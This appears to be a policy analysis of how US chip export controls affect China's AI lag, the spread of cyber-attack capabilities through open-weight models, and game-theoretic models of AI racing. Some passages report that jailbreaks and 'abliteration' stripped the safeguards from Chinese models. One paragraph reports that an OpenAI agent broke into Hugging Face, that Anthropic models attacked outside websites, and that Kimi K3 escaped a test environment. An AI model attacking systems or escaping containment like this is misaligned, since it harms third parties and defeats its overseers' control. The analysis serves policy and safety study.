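The lag varies with the timing of model releases. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145 on Epoch's index in July 2025, a level that American models had passed in April, about three months earlier. Later Chinese releases that year, from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, scored about the same, so by the end of December the lag had grown to more than eight months. Qwen3's score also had a margin of error of about 3 points either way, or nearly three months of frontier progress. The difference between a five-month lag and a seven-month lag is therefore too small to show a change.

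Most of the 2026 estimates put the lag between four and eight months, close to the average since 2023. The lag has not clearly widened under the controls. Epoch's comparison has no measurements from before the controls began in October 2022, so it provides no earlier lag for comparison.

Export controls may have slowed Chinese developers even though the lag has stayed steady. The developers might have caught up if they could have bought chips freely, and for several years they could still train on chips bought before the bans, weaker chips that Nvidia sold legally, and rented chips. The published figures may also understate the American lead, because they only compare released models. scaling01 thinks American companies were holding back their strongest models in 2026 and that their longer safety testing could add another month to the lead.

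The formula can help estimate how much of the lag comes from the controls. An American computing advantage of 16 to 1 should put Chinese models 13 to 21 months behind, but the measured lag is about seven months, so Chinese developers must be making up much of their disadvantage in other ways. The controls contribute a factor of two to four to the American advantage, which is a quarter to a half of it on a logarithmic scale. The same share of seven months is about two to three and a half months. This estimate assumes that compute explains the whole lag and that whatever shortens the lag shortens every part of it equally. Without adjusting for the shorter measured lag, the estimated delay from the controls is 3 to 10 months.

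The delay could be longer from 2027. If Chinese companies lost all their rented compute, China's expected total compute that year would fall by 32 per cent, which would add two to three months under the formula. Individual companies could lose more time. According to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot trains its models on rented compute, mostly abroad, and expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses that access. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, which is still within the range of the gap since 2023.

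### Whether scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many commentators concluded that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. R1 built on V3, whose final training run had cost only about $6 million. DeepSeek's engineers had made two improvements that are useful to a company short of chips. They reduced how much data a model must keep in memory while it processes text, and they improved "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text.

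DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

Amodei accepted that the engineering was impressive but denied that the controls were the main reason for it. He argued that V3's low cost was normal. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls fourfold each year, and V3's ability was equivalent to about half the training of American models from a year earlier, it should have cost about an eighth as much. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that meant $50 million, an eighth would be about $6 million. He also estimated that DeepSeek's whole stock of chips had cost about $1 billion, so the company had substantial resources. The factor of a half was Amodei's own guess. He also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wants stricter controls.

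Epoch AI's data make DeepSeek look better than that. V3 took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, an eighth of the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet a March 2025 version of V3 scored 136.5 on the index, while Sonnet had scored 130 nine months earlier. A fourfold yearly improvement would have cut the compute needed less than threefold over those nine months. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for Sonnet speculative, but if it is roughly right, DeepSeek was ahead of the trend.

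Chip scarcity may not be the reason Chinese models are efficient. In August 2025 OpenAI, which had far more chips, released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 139.6. DeepSeek-V3.1, released the same month, took 3.6 × 10²⁴ and scored 138.5. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored higher than both with about as much compute as OpenAI's model, though the margins of error overlap. xAI, by contrast, used about 100 times as much compute on Grok 3 as DeepSeek had on V3, for a score only two points higher. Plentiful chips may let a company waste compute, but OpenAI had plenty and was still able to train an efficient model.

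Even if the shortage produced better methods, the advantage would be temporary. A secret method that doubled China's efficiency would halve R. If R started at 4 and G was 12, the delay would fall from seven months to three, then return to seven once American developers adopted the method. They would not have to wait long, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and model weights.

Later Chinese models are both more efficient and larger. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek says V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory to store its working data as the previous generation did. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4 Pro, and Z.ai, another Beijing developer, designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion. Chinese developers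 are using their efficiency gains to build bigger models, as Amodei had expected developers everywhere to do, and they still want more chips.

### Which chips trained the Chinese models

If Chinese developers could train frontier models on Huawei's chips, the controls would delay them less, but the clearest evidence still suggests that they use Nvidia's. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on H800s, and Nvidia has said that DeepSeek complied with the controls. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek also had H100s, which no one could legally sell to China. DeepSeek's and SemiAnalysis's accounts can both be true, because DeepSeek need not have used every type of chip it owned to train V3.

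Nvidia chips outside China were crucial for Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to reporting by The Information summarised in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Business Times reports that Moonshot only now plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. One of the newspaper's sources doubted that computing capacity inside China could replace the capacity Moonshot rents.

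Claims about Chinese hardware often fail to distinguish between training a model and running it. Bloomberg Intelligence attributes some of China's recent progress to models that suit domestic chips, and in September DeepSeek announced that it was developing software tools with Huawei for the Ascend series. A model adapted to run well on Ascend chips may still have been trained on an Nvidia cluster. Running models on domestic chips does help training indirectly, by freeing more Nvidia chips for it.

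### Distillation

A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Chip controls do not stop this, because the developer needs only an account with the stronger model's provider, or several accounts under false names, and the provider generates the answers on American chips. Post-training now takes a large share of compute, so good answers from another company's model can replace some of the most compute-intensive work in building a new one.

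Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot denies that its K3 model owes its performance to distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. Reuters provides evidence that does not depend on American AI companies. Its journalists examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and concluded that Chinese developers train models on the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026).

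How much time distillation saves is much less certain. scaling01 found that Chinese models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American models' scores since about the autumn of 2025. Distillation could explain this, but so could the fact that repeating known advances is easier than making new ones. Developers may also have trained specifically for the tasks in that index. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness in cyber-attacks.

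Better evidence comes from American companies' efforts to block distillation. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5 partly because of these safeguards, according to one of the sources in The Business Times. The new limits on rented compute could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The safeguards have also slowed Moonshot, which has reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta instead. One American company's safeguards therefore achieve little if a competitor's model is nearly as good and easier to distill.

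Distillation also makes the lag depend on when American companies release their models, because Chinese developers cannot distil a model until they can get answers from it, however many chips they have. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not launch Fable 5, a public model of similar ability, until June.

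## Slower spread of dangerous capabilities

A delay of a few months in Chinese AI lowers the risk of catastrophe only if somebody uses the time. The main argument that people can use it concerns misuse. An American developer trains a model with a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, and offers it only through its own servers, where it can block requests, watch for abuse and ban users. Some months later another developer, in 2026 usually a Chinese one, publishes the weights (the trained parameters) of a model with a similar ability. Anyone can then copy that model, strip out its safeguards and run it unobserved, and no company or government can withdraw it. If chip controls postpone that release, defenders have longer to prepare, whether or not a longer lead makes American developers more careful.

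### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between the two models an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still put defences in place. They might repair software, prepare the operators of power and water systems for attacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats such measures as a complement to limiting who has a capability, because limits become less practical as more developers emerge.

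Toner says governments and developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying when an ability becomes widely available, which chip controls might do, or by predicting the ability earlier.

Export controls can only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, because the cost of training a model to a given level of ability keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this the "access effect". Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs also let the biggest spenders train better models, which the paper calls the "performance effect". The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each dangerous capability first, and they may have stronger models to defend against it.

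Suppose a model with a dangerous ability costs $100 million to train. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of hardware performance per dollar about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. If algorithms also improve 4-fold a year, the higher of the two rates used earlier, training a model with the same ability would cost about $550,000 after three years. At the lower rate of 1.68-fold, it would cost about $7.5 million. Many organisations could afford either sum, so restricting chips cannot keep a given ability scarce for long. Toner thinks chip controls are useless for stopping people from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but more realistic for limiting how many developers can train frontier models.

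Most attackers will never train a large model, but they can wait for a developer with thousands of chips to publish one. They therefore usually gain access to a dangerous capability when the first open-weight model that has it is released. Export controls can delay that release if they slow the developer who would otherwise have released first.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that this ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for not releasing the model generally. Anthropic instead gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. More than 40 companies took part at the start, including Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, and Anthropic gave them $100 million in usage credits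 (Platformer, *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic then tested both models on flaws in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit (a working attack on a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). scaling01 had expected Chinese models to take about 11 months to match Mythos Preview overall, so this ability spread much faster than that.

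Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells models with safeguards, so it has an interest in the comparison. The comparison also used Anthropic's April model, not its newest. Baptista and Chen report that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on a public test of turning flaws into attacks, while Anthropic's later Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent.

The defenders' head start was useful, but each of the 10,000 flaws discovered is repaired only once someone writes a fix and users install it. The controls also account for only part of the interval. If that part is a quarter to a half, the share estimated earlier for general ability, then without the controls the weights would have appeared between mid-June and late July, giving defenders roughly two to four months.

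Even that may overstate the controls' effect. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, released in June, and improved it through longer post-training. The post-training included practice at finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.2 had not achieved full control of a target in any of the 41 tasks that British and American government testers set it. Z.ai thus added a dangerous ability in about two months without pre-training a new model. Post-training also needs chips, but a company with a limited supply can concentrate them on one skill.

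### How far open-weight models trail in cyber-attacks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the method. The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It then looked for the earliest closed model that had done equally well.

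CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2 to the same closed model as the British short tasks. Two estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ more. CAISI put it at about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag using Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

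| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model or frontier it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, several cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
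| CAISI, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Leading US models | about 4 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Closed-weight frontier | 6 to 7 months |

These lags are averages over many skills, and on some skills there may be no lag. The Israeli security company A Security planted vulnerabilities in web applications and had seven models look for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of them in every run, more than any of the five American models. The company ran the models inside its own attack software and did not test Anthropic's models. Defenders also need to find flaws more than anything else, so the skill that has spread furthest helps both attackers and defenders. Open-weight models lag more in turning a flaw into a working attack.

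Safeguards on American models may also help preserve that lag. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a developer that distils Claude's answers gets few examples of them. Judging by GLM-5.3, this protection seems temporary, since Z.ai could train the skill directly.

UK AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, and biology could differ greatly. By late 2025, leading models outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Pilz and colleagues note that biology may strongly favour the attacker. A better model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly weaker one.

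### Safeguards in Chinese models

The leading Chinese models have safeguards, but these do little to stop a determined attacker. In July CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious cyber requests. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). But it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models in the test, though less often than other Chinese ones. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent offensive work either.

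Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests to GLM-5.3 and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past these safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against guarded Claude models. The security company Irregular, which does not develop a competing model, also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given.

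Once the weights are public, even good refusals offer limited protection. An attacker can edit the weights to suppress refusals, a technique called "abliteration", and Kumari reports that a GLM-5.3 edited this way kept most of its normal abilities. Attackers don't need many chips of their own, either. Anthropic used a smaller version of the model to build an exploit from two known flaws, with $20.40 in computing charges and 20 minutes of human attention. Chip controls can slow the training of such models but can hardly stop people from running them. Hackers have already used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, the security company CrowdStrike said in October (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

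Chinese developers have become more cautious since the summer. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for security checks and limited the model's most sensitive functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Removing an ability protects better than training a model to refuse to use it, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing skill. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

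In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Models that the government considers "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad. China's economic planning agency says it is speeding up safety standards for developers. Ding and Anderson describe the export ban as a draft, so its effect on open-weight releases is uncertain. If it stopped Chinese developers from publishing their most dangerous models, it could delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by far more than the few months that American chip controls provide.

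### Objections

Some critics think a delay of months is too short to justify the policy. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms will erode the delay, and Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, write that the controls are "only postponing the inevitable". Supporters of the controls can accept this, since an adaptation buffer is by definition temporary. But if the controls delay every Chinese model by two months, defenders get only two extra months to prepare for each new ability, however many years the controls last.

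American and European companies also publish model weights. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in 2025. The buffer ends when anyone publishes a capable model, so delaying a Chinese developer extends it only until someone else publishes one. If a Chinese model would arrive five months after the frontier and the best open-weight model from elsewhere after seven, delaying the Chinese model by three months would add only two months to the buffer.

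For now, the release of Chinese open-weight models determines when dangerous capabilities become widely available. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete on price and performance, and recommended building one. If American developers published open-weight models near the frontier, delaying Chinese models would hardly slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

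Incidents in 2026 also cast doubt on the assumption that guarded American models are safe in the meantime. In July an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported that its models had attacked outside websites. Reuters found no evidence that Chinese agents had independently escaped their operators' control, although Kimi K3 did break out of a UK AISI test environment. Slowing Chinese developers doesn't prevent such accidents at American companies, but it leaves dangerous models with companies that can still switch them off, which nobody can do once the weights are published.

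The controls can also hurt defenders by delaying models they use. Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM-5.2 after the guardrails on American models blocked its requests. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only the month before, so if the controls had delayed it by two more months, Hugging Face would have had to use a weaker model. American developers could reduce this harm by giving more defenders access to models without the usual restrictions, as Anthropic did with Glasswing.

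The hardest objection for supporters of the controls to answer is that a chip shortage could encourage open release, because other companies can then serve the developer's users. If the shortage delays a model by two months but leads its developer to publish weights it would otherwise have kept private for six months, the buffer becomes four months shorter. Recent behaviour partly fits this. Alibaba, which owns a large cloud business, has withheld its flagship's weights, while smaller companies such as Z.ai still publish theirs. But the developers have other motives. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open release as a state-supported Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. If that is the main reason, Chinese companies would publish weights even with plenty of chips.

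### When a few months would matter

The value of the delay depends on how long the defence takes. If a software company needs six months to repair its products, lengthening the buffer from five months to seven could prevent an attack. Two extra months would make little difference to a government that needs three years to build vaccine factories, unless it had started long before. The delay is therefore likely to help more against cyber-attacks than against engineered pathogens, although a pathogen could kill far more people. For biology, most of the benefit would have to come from lengthening the buffer the other way, by predicting the capability early enough to start building.

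Chip controls would reduce misuse most if a new dangerous ability needed so much compute that only a few developers could train it, if a Chinese company would otherwise be the first to publish a model with it, and if defenders already had early access and a plan. They would have almost no effect if the Chinese government banned such releases anyway, if an American company published a comparable model, or if developers could add the ability to an existing model with a few weeks of post-training, which is close to what happened with GLM-5.3.

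## How the size of a lead changes the incentive to cut safety

Delaying Chinese models could also reduce the risk that people lose control of AI, if American developers use a longer lead to be more careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei argue that a country well ahead of its rivals can spend part of its lead on safety. A developer seven months ahead could pause for three months to test a new model, or to learn how to control it, and still stay ahead, but a developer with a one-month lead would fall behind if it paused that long.

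The argument is most persuasive if the most useful safety work can't begin until AI systems are advanced. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. But they describe two reasons to think safety research depends on having advanced systems. Results from weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones, and advanced systems may be able to do some of the research themselves. If so, a month of caution just before the most dangerous system is built would improve safety more than a month of caution today.

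By the earlier estimate, though, export controls account for only two to three and a half months of a seven-month lead. A developer can use that time only once, because its rival keeps working while it pauses. It may also be reluctant to use it at all. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes Aschenbrenner's warning that a country months behind on AGI might never catch up. If so, giving up three months would be a serious risk.

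### A model with two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple model of this trade-off. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

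A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 no matter who causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen s, the follower can do one of two things:

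- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, so this is worth (1 − e)s to the follower.
- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, which is worth almost s − Δ.

The follower overtakes if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The safest choice that still lets the leader win is therefore s = Δ/e, or 1 if the lead Δ is larger than the enmity e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result, including the cap at 1, without showing the algebra.

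With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.4. The follower then gets 0.2 whether it accepts defeat (0.5 × 0.4) or overtakes (0.4 − 0.2), so it has no reason to cut safety further. The table shows what happens when the lead, the enmity or both double.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
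| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |

In this model, export controls reduce the risk only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity, and they raise the risk if enmity grows by the larger proportion. If the controls account for two to three and a half months of a seven-month lead, they have lengthened it by 40 to 100 per cent. Nobody has measured enmity on this scale, so the model provides a condition to test but does not show whether the controls have made the world safer. Once the lead exceeds the enmity, lengthening it further has no effect on the risk, but a rise in enmity can still bring the danger back.

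In the model, Δ is the developer's lead divided by the time that taking every precaution would add. If full precautions would delay a developer by 35 months, a seven-month lead gives a Δ of 0.2. If the delay would be only 14 months, the same lead gives 0.5, and with enmity of 0.5 the leader could take every precaution and still win. A lead of a few months is therefore worth much more if controlling advanced AI turns out to be fairly easy.

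In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) identify two sources of enmity. The countries may already be rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing the race would badly damage a country's security. They doubt that even bitter rivals would cut many corners to build a slightly better fighter jet. As AI becomes more powerful, enmity can rise even if relations between the two countries stay the same, and the United States might need a longer lead to keep the same level of safety.

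The model also assumes that the leader knows how dangerous its AI is. A leader uses its lead to take precautions because it would lose everything in a disaster. A company that underestimates the danger has less reason to slow down, however far ahead it is.

### Luck, secrecy and desperate followers

In the original model, even a tiny advantage in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. A team's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two scores and on a number, m, that they call decisiveness:

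chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × difference in scores))

The parameter m sets how strongly an advantage affects a team's chance of winning. With an advantage of 0.1, a team wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 99 per cent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach Δ/e. When m is low, cutting safety hardly improves a team's chances, so both teams take more precautions. The race is therefore usually most dangerous when small advantages decide it.

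Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field and to rise as researchers learn what works. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and they spent far more on it. Decisiveness may be rising in AI too, since developers can now predict some of the gains from adding compute, although new algorithms still surprise them.

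Armstrong and colleagues also found that a race can become more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. A leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

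When luck plays a large part, knowing the rival's capability can reduce the danger. In a simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues with enmity of 0.9, this knowledge made the race safer when m was below 6. A country that knows it is far behind may stop racing, while one that only fears it is behind may take risks to catch up. In the late 1950s, for example, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The case illustrates how secrecy can speed up a race, but missiles built faster are not necessarily built less safely.

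Export controls probably make China's capabilities harder to judge, because companies have reason to hide smuggled and rented chips. AI is already difficult to assess because it is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The reasoning of Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that more secrecy would increase the danger if luck matters a great deal and reduce it if small advantages are decisive.

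A different model suggests that a longer lead can be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models countries that choose between using a technology before they understand the risks and waiting until they know more. If enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. But when enmity is high, a larger gap increases the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the research. A capable follower may then see a reckless gamble as its only chance, or may even consider attacking the leader.

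In the original model, such gambles don't happen because the leader knows exactly how far it must lower its own safety to make them pointless. Real governments and companies don't know this. So lengthening the American lead could increase the risk if China is very hostile and close enough to win by cutting safety, even if the controls created no new hostility. If China is too far behind for a gamble to work, a longer lead could reduce the risk. A lag of four to eight months looks closer to the first case.

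In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine races in which the loser's precautions matter. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. This version seems more realistic for AI, since Chinese developers would not stop work after an American company reached AGI. An American developer's caution would achieve little if a careless Chinese developer lost control of a similar system seven months later, unless people had used those months to prepare a defence.

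### Prisoner's dilemma, chicken or stag hunt

In another set of models, two countries choose whether to race at all. People who favour racing usually describe the situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a *stag hunt*, each country would prefer to hold back if it were confident the other would too. In *chicken*, each wants to race if the other holds back, but to hold back if the other races.

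The case for export controls depends partly on whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither side can rely on the other's promise of restraint without enforcement, so staying ahead looks sensible. Reassurance matters more in a stag hunt, where a policy meant to win a race could start one if it lengthens the lead but destroys trust.

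In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when each game arises. In their model, two equal countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. The country that builds AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls from 0.5 to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

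A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game like the stag hunt, where it is stable for both to hold back or for both to accelerate. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1 and a stag hunt if c is 4.

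Abraham and colleagues assume that the second country to accelerate adds no further danger, so a country always does best to accelerate if its rival does. They acknowledge that dropping this assumption would change the game. The first two rows of the table follow the RAND model, and the last two use the same numbers but let the second country add to the danger.

| Danger added by first country to accelerate | Danger added by second | Best choice if rival holds back | Best choice if rival accelerates | Game |
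|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Accelerate | Accelerate | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0 | Hold back | Accelerate | Stag hunt |
| 1 | 5 | Accelerate | Hold back | Chicken |
| 4 | 4 | Hold back | Hold back | No dilemma |

A country should accelerate whenever its gain of 2.4 exceeds the danger its own acceleration adds. The game becomes chicken if two reckless projects are much more dangerous than one, though Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic. People who disagree about which game the United States and China are playing may therefore really disagree about how much danger a second reckless project would add.

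The two countries in the RAND model are equal, but one way to add a lead is to change their odds of winning. Suppose the United States would build AGI first 90 per cent of the time at the normal pace, and neither country could shift those odds by more than ten percentage points by accelerating alone. The most either could gain is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, which is less than the loss of 1 in the first row, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. A large lead can therefore make both countries less tempted to race, because extra speed hardly affects who wins. But a bigger difference between winning and losing (A − B) makes them more tempted, much as enmity does in the earlier model.

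*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares racing with a complete pause. A pause is worth 0, winning with an AI that people can control is worth W, and losing control costs D. If the chance of losing control is q, building AGI while the other country pauses is worthwhile only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, or:

q < W / (W + D)

The threshold for the risk of losing control is 50 per cent if losing control is as bad as winning is good, and 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if the other does too. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so on their estimates the United States and China could both prefer a pause.

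The size of the lead doesn't affect this threshold, because a country that builds alone faces no competitor, but it does affect whether the leader wants a mutual pause. The essay assumes that losing the race is as bad as winning is good. If losing control is nine times as bad as losing the race, a country with a 60 per cent chance of winning would prefer racing to a mutual pause if q, the chance of losing control, is below about 2 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, that limit rises to about 8 per cent. A longer lead could therefore make an agreement less attractive to Washington.

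Other researchers arrive at the stag hunt with different arguments. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls it a "trust dilemma". It argues that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would give one country a decisive military advantage, racing to build it would also be extremely dangerous, so states that want to survive should prefer to cooperate. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) argues that one country's use of an AI model need not stop another from using it. That is true of ordinary models, but it doesn't address the fear that whoever first builds a much stronger system could dominate everyone else.

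*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, cooperation between the United States and China would produce the most economic growth, but each country's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other.

Leaders' beliefs about the risk matter more here than the true risk. If both governments think AI is easy to control, they will act as though they are in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the real danger should make both want to stop. Evidence that persuaded both of the danger could slow the race more than a few extra months of American lead.

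### Competition among American companies

The main objection to the argument for a longer lead is that American companies also race one another. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, Δ is the gap between the leader and the second-placed team, whichever country that team is in. If the second-placed team is an American company one month behind the leader, and the best Chinese company is seven months behind the leader, lengthening China's delay to nine months leaves Δ at one month.

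More competitors also make a close second more likely. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two teams is half as large with five teams as with two. If the teams also know each other's capabilities and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent.

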